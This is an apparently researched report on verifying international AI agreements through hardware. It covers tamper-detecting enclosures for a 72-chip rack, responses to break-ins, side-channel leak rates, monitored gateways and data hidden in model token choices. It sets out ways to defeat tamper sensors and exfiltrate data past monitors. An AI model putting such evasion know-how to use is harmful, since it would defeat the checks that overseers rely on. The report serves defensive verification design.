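Petrie and Aarne suggest that the whole system could add 1–2% to the owner's costs in typical cases before it becomes a significant burden, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level backing. They call these figures a rough guess. The figures don't seem to be based on a survey or a budget, but they are useful for ruling out designs.

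For a 72-chip rack, 1–2% is about one chip, 5% is between three and four, and 20% is about fourteen. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a rack that nobody may open for a year could lose up to eleven chips, or 15% of its capacity. The owner could install spares in advance, but these would use up most of even the highest budget. If both sides open the rack together every eight weeks, it would develop at most about 1.7 faults between visits. Failed chips would be out of use for four weeks on average, reducing the rack's capacity by about 1.2%.

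Joint openings are therefore much cheaper than spares, at least before counting inspectors' pay. The estimate also assumes that each fault affects only one chip, but a failed switch could affect many. Petrie and Aarne note that racks of this type tolerate a dead chip better than Google's chips do, because Google connects its chips in a grid, where one failure complicates routing for the others.

### Containerised data centres

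Some owners cannot let inspectors know where their hardware is, because an enemy who knows the location of a military computer can bomb it. Harack and colleagues propose putting such hardware in a standard shipping container, which is mobile and looks like millions of others.

Engineers from both sides would first check the contents at a joint facility, then close the container and switch on its monitoring. The Prover could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending the Verifier evidence that its contents were unchanged and its work was permitted, and the Prover would route all messages through its network to hide the container's location. If contact broke off for longer than an agreed time, the Prover would have to bring the container back for inspection.

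The monitoring data could still reveal the container's location. Harack and colleagues describe how a Verifier might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and check when the container's sensors register it. The delay gives the distance from the event, and a few events in different places give the container's position.

The precision depends on the clock and the speed of the signal. Seismic waves travel at very roughly 6 kilometres a second, so a reading timed to the nearest second gives the distance to within a few kilometres. If the container reports only one-minute averages, the uncertainty grows to about 360 kilometres, though the Verifier could reduce it by repeating the event. Slower signals are more dangerous to the Prover because they give the distance more precisely. With sound in air, a one-minute average still gives it to within about 20 kilometres, if the sound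 carries that far.

Harack and colleagues suggest shielding, less precise sensors, blurred timing, and software that analyses the readings without showing them to the Verifier, though they do not expect any of these to be perfect. The regular messages that show the container is still in contact could also reveal roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The Prover's network could hold back replies so that they all arrive after the same delay.

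Heat is harder to disguise. Each chip in the rack can give off up to 1,200 watts, so the chips in four racks could produce about 350 kilowatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared imaging can detect undeclared data centres by their heat. A container in a busy port or next to a factory might escape notice, but one in an empty field probably would not.

Repairs are also awkward, since the container has to go to the joint facility every time it is opened. At the Llama 3 rate, a four-rack container could have a hardware fault every eight days, so the Prover would have to leave failed chips in place and gradually lose capacity. Hidden locations are a problem for the Verifier too, because if its satellites spot a container of AI chips, it cannot easily tell whether the container is a declared one.

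Harack and colleagues call the whole proposal highly speculative. They think it might work best in an agreement that restricts containers to running finished models and keeps development of new ones in large data centres at known sites. A state that left the agreement would then expose its development hardware to attack, while much of the hardware it needs in a war would stay hidden. This could make withdrawal less tempting without a self-destruct mechanism, but it relies on the threat of bombing data centres.

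### A specification for one 72-chip rack

The rack in the running example doesn't need to be hidden, and its owner has promised not to train models above a certain size. Petrie and Aarne describe NVIDIA's version, in which each compute tray holds four AI chips, two ordinary processors and four network cards, so 72 chips fill 18 trays. Nine switches connect the chips to each other. Each tray also has eight slots for storage drives. Together, the network cards and drive slots provide more than 200 places where somebody could attach a cable or a device, not counting the separate management network. Most of these places have to be inside the boundary.

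The specification below covers this rack. Its attack time and inspection interval are placeholders. Petrie and Aarne say that the cost of breaking into each additional device is hard to estimate, so only tests on the finished enclosure could justify a figure such as ten weeks.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Contents | 72 AI chips in 18 trays, with their processors, network cards and nine switches. The AI chips count as untrusted. |
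| Claim to prove | Since the last inspection, this rack has trained no model above the agreed size, and all its data traffic has passed through the monitored gateway. |
| Outside the claim | Undeclared hardware, and anything the Prover does after it openly leaves the agreement. |
| Prover as attacker | Covert, with hundreds of specialists and unlimited physical access between inspections. |
| Verifier as attacker | Seeks secrets or a means of sabotage, and has helped to design the enclosure. |
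| Other attackers | A manufacturer that has inserted a backdoor, and a third state in RAND's highest class that needs only this one rack. |
| Protection | Tamper evidence on the whole boundary. Keys and stored data erased on intrusion. No disabling of the chips. |
| Resistance | At least ten weeks of undisturbed work to get in without leaving a trace. |
| Inspection | Every eight weeks, and whenever reports stop without explanation. |
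| Boundary | A shell around the rack, with about a metre of empty space on every side to make eavesdropping harder, inside a monitored building. |
| Permitted crossings | One data gateway, electrical power, coolant, and separate sensors with their own keys. Drive slots and all other ports stay inside the shell. |
| Digital interfaces | Both sides assume that an attacker knows an unpublished flaw in each one. No single flaw may both permit forbidden work and hide it. |
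| Repair | Failed chips stay switched off until the next joint visit. Nobody opens the shell unless both sides are present. |
| Location | Declared and fixed, away from weapons sites. |
| Added cost | Target of 5%. Up to 20% if both governments back the agreement at the highest level. |
| Change if the agreement must survive withdrawal | Add overt attackers, and require the enclosure to disable the chips permanently before anyone can bypass the checks. |

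## Detecting tampering and responding to it

The specification calls for a shell that records every intrusion and erases the keys when somebody gets in. Engineers have built barriers like this for decades to protect nuclear material, payment terminals and the plug-in cards that hold banks' encryption keys. Most published tests involve a circuit board or a single computer, so anyone protecting a rack has to work out which designs scale up.

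### Seals

A seal connects two parts, such as a door and its frame, and breaks when somebody separates them. An attacker can still try to replace the broken seal with a copy. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) describes how the IAEA makes copying difficult. Each seal has random features, such as scratches and blobs of solder in a metal cap, or randomly cut optical fibres. Technicians record these features when they install the seal, and a laboratory later compares the returned seal with the record.

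A seal needs no power, but the Verifier learns of a break-in only when someone examines it. An intact seal on the door also doesn't rule out a hole in the back wall. Petrie and Aarne think seals would be fairly simple to adapt to AI hardware, as would the round-the-clock cameras that data centres typically already have.

Thicker walls would not help much. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture in which David Boak of the NSA said that even the best safes would withstand an expert's brute-force attack for only several minutes, and steel has not become much harder since. The ten weeks of resistance in the specification would therefore have to come from the difficulty of getting in without setting off a sensor.

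### Conductive meshes

A hardware security module is a small computer that stores cryptographic keys and destroys them if someone attacks it. Most are wrapped in a thin foil printed with fine conductive tracks. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks, and a drill that cuts one sets off an alarm.

Mesh quality varies a lot. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) compares two commercial modules. IBM's 4765 has four layers of tracks, at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer, under a resin that resists tools and solvents. The layout differs between modules, so an attacker who dissects one learns less about the others. HP's Atalla module has a single loop with tracks and gaps 1 mm wide, and its layout doesn't vary. It still reached level 4, the highest in FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for such devices. The only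 apparent difference from the level 3 version is that it also erases its keys when the temperature leaves a set range. Buyers therefore can't assume that a level 4 module has a fine mesh.

Payment industry rules imply that a mesh should detect a hole 0.3 mm wide. According to Immler and colleagues, a real attack would need several holes of that size or a single hole of 3–6 mm. Götte and Scheuermann identify the edges of the mesh, the openings for cables and the monitoring circuit as weak spots. Small changes are also hard to measure. Short-circuiting a 5 mm square of a 10 cm by 10 cm mesh changes the total resistance by only 0.25%, which a change in temperature could hide.

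False alarms are most likely in transit. The circuit has to run on a battery from the day it leaves the factory, and the keys are lost if the battery runs out. Heat, cold or vibration during shipping can set off the circuit, so suppliers typically send such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35°C for the 4765.

### The IBM 4758, from sensor to erased key

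The IBM 4758, a secure coprocessor from around the turn of the century, shows how the parts work together. The steps below follow Götte and Scheuermann's summary of the account by the 4758's designers, Smith and Weingart, except for the last two, which follow Immler and colleagues' general description of battery-backed modules of this type.

1. A foil with conductive tracks surrounds the core of the module.
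2. A circuit inside the foil checks the tracks for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity.
3. Other sensors measure temperature and radiation, because an attacker could use either to interfere with the memory. Very cold memory chips, for example, can hold data for some time after losing power.
4. The keys are stored only in memory that needs constant power, which a battery supplies when the host computer is off. An alarm wipes this memory at once.
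5. Without the keys, any data encrypted with them are unreadable, and the module can no longer sign anything as itself.

The mesh encloses the sensors, the erasing circuit and the keys, so an attacker has to get through the mesh before reaching the equipment that monitors it. Protection still depends on the erasing circuit, which Immler and colleagues warn could fail.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) reports that the security engineer Ross Anderson examined the 4758 and found that it offered good protection against physical attack. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor. Even with the mesh intact, a flaw in the module's software can expose the keys.

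### Walls that contain the key

Immler and colleagues designed a cover intended to work without a battery. It is a flexible circuit board, 14 cm square, with a fine mesh of electrodes. Neighbouring electrodes act as tiny capacitors, and random manufacturing variation gives each cover a different set of capacitances. At the factory, the device measures these capacitances, derives a key from them, saves data for correcting later measurement errors, and discards the key.

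Each time the device starts, it checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits. It then measures the capacitances again and corrects errors in the measurements to recover the same key. A hole in the mesh changes the capacitances, so the device cannot recover the key and its data stay encrypted. While the device is running, the key is in ordinary memory and the device has to monitor the mesh continuously, as in a conventional module.

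A 2018 version was an envelope that required a special manufacturing process, but the 2019 cover uses a standard one. This may be as useful to two rival states as getting rid of the battery, because neither would depend on a single supplier that it might not trust.

The researchers took measurements from 115 covers, attacked some of them and ran environmental tests. They say the results support the design, and they aim for security comparable to level 3 of the US standard. They assume an attacker who only tries to penetrate the cover, making holes at least 0.3 mm wide.

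This approach works only if the wall stays the same for years. CCC's *Physical unclonable functions* (2019), a talk by a doctoral researcher working on such enclosures, lists sensitivity to ageing and environmental conditions among the drawbacks. If the capacitances drift too far, the device loses its key even without an attack. Petrie and Aarne add that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and that an attacker might read the key as it moves through the electronics.

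A promise about future use is harder still, because losing the key also has to stop the chips from working. The key could encrypt firmware the chips need, but an attacker who obtained this firmware once could use it on every chip. Petrie and Aarne note that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

Researchers are still working on the theory, for example in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025). *AI Chip Enclosures*, an undated pitch for a start-up, says that attackers cannot penetrate, remove or reproduce its layer without detection, but it offers no test data.

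### Radio sensing

Radio can monitor the whole space inside a metal case, whereas a mesh protects a surface. Staat and colleagues put two antennas in the case. One transmits a signal, and the other receives it after it has bounced off everything inside. The system records a reference measurement during setup and raises an alarm when a later measurement differs from it by more than a set threshold.

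To test this, a robot pushed needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. The researchers then spent ten days testing a working Dell server, whose processors alternated between idling and full load. This needle was 1 mm thick and went in 40 mm. During setup, the system had discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal operation. It detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than $5 each.

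These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers left out 53 of the lid's 170 usable holes, most of them in a region the antennas barely covered. More antennas might fix the coverage. The method is also weak close to the walls, and the researchers did not test plastic needles, which would disturb the signal less. There were no false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold above every measurement of the untouched server.

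A successor paper, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025), considers a more capable attacker. Someone with an exact copy of the computer could measure how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change. A Prover with thousands of identical servers could easily find a copy. The paper's defence is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each with two settings. The system keeps the settings secret, so the attacker doesn't know what to cancel. In simulated attacks at the most favourable frequencies, the system missed fewer than 10% of insertions.

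Another experiment tested the system with a fan running. A robot inserted a needle 0.3 mm thick to a depth of 20 mm at 250 places in a desktop computer. The results below are for a narrow band of 20 MHz. In a separate test with the original design's full 7 GHz band, the system missed no insertions.

| Reflector panel | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Missed insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
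| Random settings | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings | On | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the panel helps a great deal, but a system that measured once a minute and raised a false alarm on 2.4% of measurements would still raise about 35 a day. The zeros also understate the false alarm rate, because the researchers set each threshold at the highest value they had seen without a needle. If that was the highest of 250 similar measurements, the next one has about a 1 in 250 chance of exceeding it, or roughly six false alarms a day. A real system could wait for several high readings in a row, but it would then react more slowly. On this evidence, radio sensing is suitable for alerting a guard but not for destroying chips.

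### Spinning meshes

An attacker can work slowly and carefully on a mesh that stays still. To prevent this, Götte and Scheuermann propose rotating the mesh around a stationary computer at about 1,000 revolutions per minute. An accelerometer on the rotating part, 10 cm from the axis, measures about 100 g. If somebody slows the mesh to half speed, the reading falls to a quarter, which triggers the alarm. A person trying to rotate with the mesh would experience about five times the acceleration that humans can tolerate for more than a moment.

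Their prototype combines a coarse mesh made from ordinary circuit boards with an accelerometer designed for cars. They used it to test the sensor and the transfer of power and data to the rotating part, and concluded that such a system already offers a useful level of security. The prototype is weak where the shaft passes through the mesh. An attacker could also build a robot that turns with the mesh, which would be within the means of any state.

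Earthquakes are unlikely to cause false alarms, because the sensor measures about 100 g in normal operation and even the strongest earthquakes stay far below that. For comparison, the structure of a car experiences about 10 g in a crash at 30 km/h. However, worn bearings or an electrical fault could still cause a false alarm by stopping the mesh.

Technicians can take the device apart and repair it, and air can flow through gaps in the mesh. However, a mesh around a whole rack would need a radius of about 60 cm. It would have to turn at 390 revolutions per minute to subject an attacker to 100 g. This is slower than a smaller mesh would need to turn, but the edge would still move at almost 90 km/h. A spinning machine taller than a person would be a hazard to everyone who worked near it. Spinning meshes are more promising for a single server or for the unit that holds the keys.

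### What attackers have defeated

Staat and colleagues list several publicly known attacks. Researchers used needles to get past the tamper protection of two payment terminals and obtained card details and PINs. Others bypassed the tamper detection of individual chips by probing them from the back. On some laptops, attackers recovered the disk encryption key by reading signals on the security chip's wires, which unlocked the machine completely. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggest that the NSA can intercept equipment in transit and add a backdoor that the recipient would almost certainly not find.

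The accounts cited here seldom include the cost of an attack, and manufacturers keep their designs secret. The lack of a publicly known break is also weak evidence about what a state can do in secret.

### Alarms, erased keys and disabled chips

Raising an alarm is the mildest response. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each unit send a regular "all OK" signal, so that cutting its connection also raises an alarm. If the alarm is false, both sides have to go through an unnecessary inspection. But under the specification, inspectors go to the rack whenever reports stop without explanation, so a Verifier could gain extra access to the site by disrupting the connection. The agreement should limit what inspectors may see on such visits.

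Erasing the keys stops the work and destroys any data that the Prover has not backed up. Owners of hardware security modules guard against such losses by storing the same secrets in several modules in different places. A Prover could do the same with its models, as long as the rules let it move encrypted copies. The signing key should not be backed up, because someone with a copy could forge reports. The two sides therefore have to install a new signing key after every false alarm.

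A cheating Prover might also set off the alarm on purpose to destroy records. If the gateway has already sent its commitments to the Verifier, the Prover gains little from this and has to explain the interruption.

Permanent disabling is the only response that works against a Prover that no longer cares about getting caught. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a milder one:

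- Large capacitors can send a destructive surge through the chip. Engineers could add them to existing hardware without changing the main chip.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A manufacturer could scatter thousands or millions through a chip that only works if they stay open. This is highly effective but requires a new chip design.
- Nanothermite on the chip's surface can burn out critical parts. Petrie and Aarne call this more experimental, and a data centre's fire officer would probably have other words for it.
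- The device can delete a key that the chip needs to start, or the calibration values for its connections. If the manufacturer keeps copies, it may be able to restore a chip after an accident, but a state that obtained the copies could restore one too.

With the first three, a single false alarm can destroy all 72 chips in the rack, and a rival could cause one deliberately. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely through the software. This is sensible, but someone could still set off the sensors physically. Staat and colleagues say that an attacker would gain nothing by jamming their radio, since this would only trigger the response. That is true of a thief who wants the keys, but a rival could trigger the response as an inexpensive way to disable the rack.

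Power cuts present a similar problem. Staat and colleagues say that a device has to treat a loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the sensors while the power was off. A battery only delays this. If the chips still work after the battery runs down, the Prover can unplug the rack, wait, and then tamper with it. If the device disables the chips just before the battery runs down, a rival that can keep the power off for long enough can destroy the hardware without going near it.

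Requiring agreement between sensors can reduce accidents. Suppose there are five sensors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, independently of the others. If any one of them can disable the chips, the chance of an accident is about 5% a year. If two have to agree, it is about 0.1%. This seems a good trade, even though an attacker then has to defeat only four sensors instead of five. But earthquakes and power failures affect all the sensors at once, so requiring agreement would help mainly against faulty parts. A cautious design would erase the keys when any one sensor responds, and disable the chips only when several different types do.

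### Heat, pipes and cables

Conventional meshes trap heat. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a layer of heat-conducting resin 5 cm square and 5 mm thick has a thermal resistance of 2°C per watt. If the processor can be at most 60°C hotter than the surrounding air, it can use only 30 watts, compared with a theoretical 600 watts under an ordinary cooler. At 1,200 watts, the AI chips in the rack would need a temperature difference of 2,400°C, or 600°C with four times the resin area.

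The mesh therefore has to be either very thin and thermally conductive or outside the cooling system, and Petrie and Aarne discuss both options. If it is outside, the coolant pipes have to pass through it. The 72 chips alone can produce about 86 kilowatts of heat. If water carries all of this away and warms by 10°C, the rack needs about two litres a second. At a flow speed of two metres a second, the pipe has to be about 3.5 cm wide, more than a hundred times the width of the hole that a fine mesh should detect. A second pipe has to carry the water out.

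Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Radio sensors would monitor the foam's shape. A similar layer might work for liquids, but it would slow the flow and require stronger pumps. They also suggest keeping the coolant in a closed loop inside the shell and passing the heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger in the wall. This seems better for the rack because no open pipe crosses the boundary. However, the exchanger's plates must be thin enough to conduct heat, so they would need their own sensors, and fixing a leak inside the shell would require opening it.

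Liquid cooling might make radio sensing more reliable, because there would be fewer fans to cause false alarms. But pumps and hoses also vibrate, so somebody would have to test this on a real rack.

Cables are easier to protect, because the specification allows only one data gateway and the power supply to cross the boundary. The IAEA has an electronic seal that monitors a cable for tampering, and a 1988 patent describes a cable inside a pipe of pressurised gas, where a leak reveals an intrusion. Either method could protect the short stretch of cable through the wall.

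The shell's size creates further problems. If the rack is about 60 cm wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres high, a shell with a metre of space around and above it has a surface of about 50 square metres. Lining it would take more than 2,500 of Immler and colleagues' covers, with seams between them. But because of the empty space, the shell doesn't have to detect such small holes. A short needle through the wall wouldn't reach the rack, so an attacker would have to bring in a long tool or climb inside, both of which are much easier to detect.

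*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out measures to protect AI models, already calls for shielded rack enclosures in buildings with secure entry vestibules. Radio sensing also requires a closed metal shell.

Regular repairs rule out some tamper-detection designs. Under the specification, the two sides open the shell every eight weeks, and they would have to replace a mesh set in resin each time. Radio sensing only needs a new reference measurement after the shell is closed, though both sides have to be sure that nobody added anything before they take that measurement.

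### Choosing a design for the rack

Petrie and Aarne don't recommend a single enclosure. The table applies their options to the rack, together with the test results above.

| Option | Needs a battery | Effect of a break-in | Suitability for existing racks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident shell with seals and cameras | Not for the seals | Inspectors find damage or see it on video | Good | The warning may come weeks late |
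| Wall that contains the key | No, while the device is off | The device cannot recover its key | Poor for the shell, better for a small unit inside it | Ageing can destroy the key, and live monitoring is still necessary |
| Live sensors that erase keys | Yes | Keys are gone within moments | Possible, but untested at this size | False alarms stop the work |
| Live sensors that disable chips | Yes | The chips never work again | Possible with capacitors, not with antifuses | A false alarm or a rival can destroy the rack |

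Two layers together might meet the specification, though no single option does. The outer shell would have seals, cameras and radio sensors, all of which tolerate regular openings and a lot of heat. A much smaller box inside the shell would hold the signing key and the processor that uses it, behind a fine mesh like the 4758's. This processor could probably run on less than 30 watts, so the mesh would not overheat it. The hardware that encrypts all the rack's traffic might need more power, in which case it would have to sit outside the inner box.

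If the sensors in the shell detected an intrusion, the inner box would erase its keys and cut power to the AI chips, whose working memory soon loses its contents. Stored data would stay encrypted. An attacker who wanted the signing key would have to get through both layers. After a false alarm, the Prover would lose some work and need a joint visit, but would not lose any chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG for existing chips in less than two years. That may be realistic for the two-layer design, since most of its parts already exist. It looks optimistic for an enclosure that disables the chips, because its sensors would need to produce far fewer false alarms than the radio prototypes have.

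## Controlling the signals and data that cross the boundary

The 72-chip rack in its closed shell still needs power, coolant and a network connection, all of which can carry data, as can radio waves and sound. Even a channel that the specification permits can carry more than the two sides agreed to.

The Verifier worries that the rack will do forbidden work and pass the results to the Prover, whose staff are just outside the shell. The Prover worries that its models and data will reach the Verifier. The Verifier can tolerate a slow leak to the Prover, because smuggling out a newly trained model takes hundreds of billions of bits. But one bit can answer a question about a military model, so the Prover can tolerate almost no leak to the Verifier.

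### From a list of channels to a leak test

The two sides can work through the problem in four steps:

1. List every route by which a signal could cross the shell, including routes that nobody intends to use.
2. Estimate how fast each route could carry data if an attacker hid good equipment inside.
3. Decide whether to block the route, make its signal coarser, or record the signal as evidence.
4. Test for leaks to each side, and repeat the tests whenever somebody has opened the shell.

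*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers much of this topic for whole data centres. It is based on a three-week literature search, so the rates below come from other people's laboratory demonstrations and a few estimates. The radio test is MIRI's, and the other tests extend the same idea.

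| Channel | Rate an attacker might reach | Treatment | Leak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kbit/s next to the machine, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Metal shell and jamming | Run a transmitter inside and measure outside |
| Power cables | 1 kbit/s with software alone, several Mbit/s with a hidden modem | Filters and added noise; coarser meter readings | Inject a known signal inside and look for it on the cable outside |
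| Sound in air | 800 kbit/s over 0.7 m | Metal walls and bends in the air ducts | Play ultrasound inside and listen outside |
| Sound in solids | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel | Vibration dampers under the rack, air around it | Vibrate the rack and measure the floor and shell |
| Coolant | 4 Mbit/s as sound, an estimated several hundred kbit/s as an electrical signal | Ground the water and let it fall through air at one point | Send both kinds of signal along the inner pipe |
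| Hidden optical fibre | An estimated 1 Mbit/s or more | Inspection; conversion of light to electricity and back at the boundary | Send light of an unapproved colour and check that none emerges |
| Data gateway | The full speed of the link | Turn the traffic into evidence | Hide a known file in the outputs and see whether the checks find it |
| People | A whole model on one storage device | Guards and searches | Have a tester try to carry a device in and out |

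The radio figures are the most worrying because the attack needs only the memory chips already in a server. An ultrasonic attack needs a transmitter, which has no legitimate use in a server, so any transmitter an inspector finds is a violation. The coolant figures also affect the shell's design, because sound can pass through the thin plates of a heat exchanger in the wall. The exchanger keeps tools out, but the water still needs a gap somewhere to block the sound.

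The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets an upper limit on all these rates. A channel that spans a range of frequencies *B*, with signal power *S* and noise power *N*, can carry at most

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second

The defender can therefore weaken the signal or add noise. To limit leakage across a 1 GHz-wide band to 1 kbit/s, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. According to MIRI, some enclosures built to an NSA specification weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion at many frequencies, but a shell with openings for coolant and cables would be hard to shield that well. MIRI proposes a cheaper metal shell whose openings have at least two right-angle bends, with a jammer inside. The Verifier can still use a receiver to listen for hidden transmitters if the jammer pauses at unpredictable moments, or if the receiver has a copy of the jamming noise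 to subtract.

A jammer could also blind the radio system that monitors the inside of the shell for tampering. That system might be able to take measurements during the pauses, but somebody would have to test the two together.

Power cables are harder to protect than walls because a filter has to let the mains current through, and commercial filters typically also pass signals in the kilohertz range. MIRI calculates that an unfiltered band of 10 kHz can carry 10 kbit/s per cable if the signal is as strong as the noise, and 67 kbit/s if it is 100 times stronger. Its example has eight power cables for each of eight racks, so filters alone would allow a leak of 80 to 530 kbit/s per rack. MIRI expects added noise to reduce the leak to tens of bits per second per cable.

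The parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks if each costs $4 million, as MIRI assumes. If a single rack needed the whole set, the parts would cost 1–4% of its price. That is within the specification's 5% target but leaves little for guards, inspections and everything else.

### What power readings give away

Information can also leave through the shell's own sensors. Harack and colleagues warn about power readings taken 1,000 times a second, based on a 2025 work by Lagerros. They don't give a leak rate, but the theorem sets an upper limit on the rate of a deliberate leak.

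Suppose a component from the Verifier's country secretly varies the rack's power draw to send out data, with a signal 100 times stronger than the noise. A meter that takes 1,000 readings a second captures frequencies up to 500 Hz, so the Verifier could receive at most about 3,300 bits a second. If the meter reports only one-minute averages, the limit falls to about 11 bits a minute, even though averaging also reduces the noise.

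Power averages pose little risk of leaking a large model, which would take tens of thousands of years to send out at 11 bits a minute. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only 23 minutes, or about a day and a half if the averages were hourly and rounded to the nearest kilowatt. Even the averages are therefore best left to jointly approved checking software.

According to Harack and colleagues, even detailed readings cannot reliably show what kind of work the chips did, but averages are enough to estimate how much they did. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose using such an estimate to check that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. They warn that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or stress-tested.

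### Four digital perimeters

A digital perimeter is a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. Harack and colleagues describe four ways to build one. All four assume that nobody can bring in extra equipment, that the two sides control who goes in, and that they have checked that the hardware inside has no other way to communicate.

| Perimeter | How it works | What it proves | What else it assumes |
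|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No signal can enter or leave. Couriers carry encrypted files and deliver the keys separately. | No data left except what the couriers carried. | The two sides have thought of every radio, acoustic and human route. |
| Network verification | A gateway sends the Verifier a cryptographic commitment for all traffic. | The Prover cannot alter the record of what passed through the gateway. | The gateway sees all traffic, and the Prover keeps the data for later checks. |
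| Cryptographic boundary | A gateway encrypts every output under a key from each side, and accepts only inputs encrypted with both sides' keys. | Neither side can read an output without the other's consent. | The gateway encrypts everything, and nobody has obtained both private keys. |
| Network verification with a cryptographic boundary | The gateway does both jobs. | The Verifier has a record of all traffic, and a stolen copy is unreadable. | No single flaw in the gateway defeats both protections. |

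Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify a facility with an air gap, even though an air gap seems the safest option. It would also block the commitments, so the Verifier would learn nothing until a courier or inspector arrived. Network verification suits a rack that serves users all day, but it does not stop data from leaving, and the Verifier may discover a violation in the records too late.

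A cryptographic boundary can hold back a finished model until it has passed its tests. Before the training run, each side generates a pair of keys and installs the public key, which can only encrypt, in the gateway. When the run ends, the gateway encrypts the model under both public keys, and the Prover stores the result. Neither side can decrypt the model alone, because each holds only one of the two private keys. If the model passes, the Verifier gives its private key to the Prover, which then removes both layers of encryption. Each model needs new keys, because the Prover could use the Verifier's old private key to remove the Verifier's layer from any other model encrypted with the same pair.

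This gives the Prover a reason to resolve discrepancies quickly, because it has paid for a model it cannot use. It also gives the Verifier a veto. Harack and colleagues note that if the agreement collapsed at this point, the Prover would presumably never get the model and would have to train it again. The method is also impractical for a chatbot, because every answer would need the Verifier's key. The rack could use commitments for all traffic and two-key encryption for model files, but the Prover could then try to disguise a model as ordinary chat.

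### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Everything described so far depends on the gateway. Harack and colleagues raised the possibility that no single device would be acceptable to both sides. They asked whether independently designed devices could make the same commitments, with only the Prover's device copying the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) develops a similar idea, in which each side relies only on its own processors.

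The design uses optical splitters, which copy the light in one glass fibre into others. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that the simplest kind is just fused glass, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. Data travel through the gateway in small units called packets, and an outgoing packet goes through these stages:

1. The two sides prepare random numbers in advance. Each side's device commits to its own numbers before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two, so neither side can choose the result.
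2. The gateway overwrites the free fields in the packet's header with these numbers, because the Prover could otherwise hide data there. Fixed values would be easier to check, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections.
3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets can also carry a message.
4. The Verifier's processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
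5. The Prover's equipment retransmits the hash to the Verifier, which removes any message in its timing or in the light itself. Through splitters, the Prover checks that nothing except the correct hash has left, and the Verifier's processor checks that the Prover has not changed it.
6. The Prover stores the packets' contents in readable form.

The Verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the Prover to feed the original data into a secure checking facility. The Prover fails the check if the data are missing or do not match the hashes. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has a 0.3% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a model sent out in many pieces, but unlikely to catch one short message.

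A plain hash does not hide data that the Verifier can guess, because the Verifier can hash each guess and compare. Predictable messages therefore need a secret random value mixed in before hashing.

Cankaya and colleagues had not yet tested the design in hardware when they published it. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, but other researchers have built header-cleaning equipment that works at 100 Gbit/s.

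### Data hidden in permitted outputs

Even a perfect gateway cannot interpret the data passing through it. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and usually picks each one at random from several likely candidates. A cheating Prover could make the rack pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The answer would look normal, and it would match the commitment because it is the answer the rack sent. Harack and colleagues mention a similar trick that uses the last digits of timestamps and other numbers, which people normally take for noise.

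The best defence is to repeat the computation. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the Prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output can carry. If the Prover has declared the random numbers that the model used, a second run should pick almost exactly the same tokens. Small differences remain because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The check has to tolerate these differences, so a dishonest Prover can hide a little data in them.

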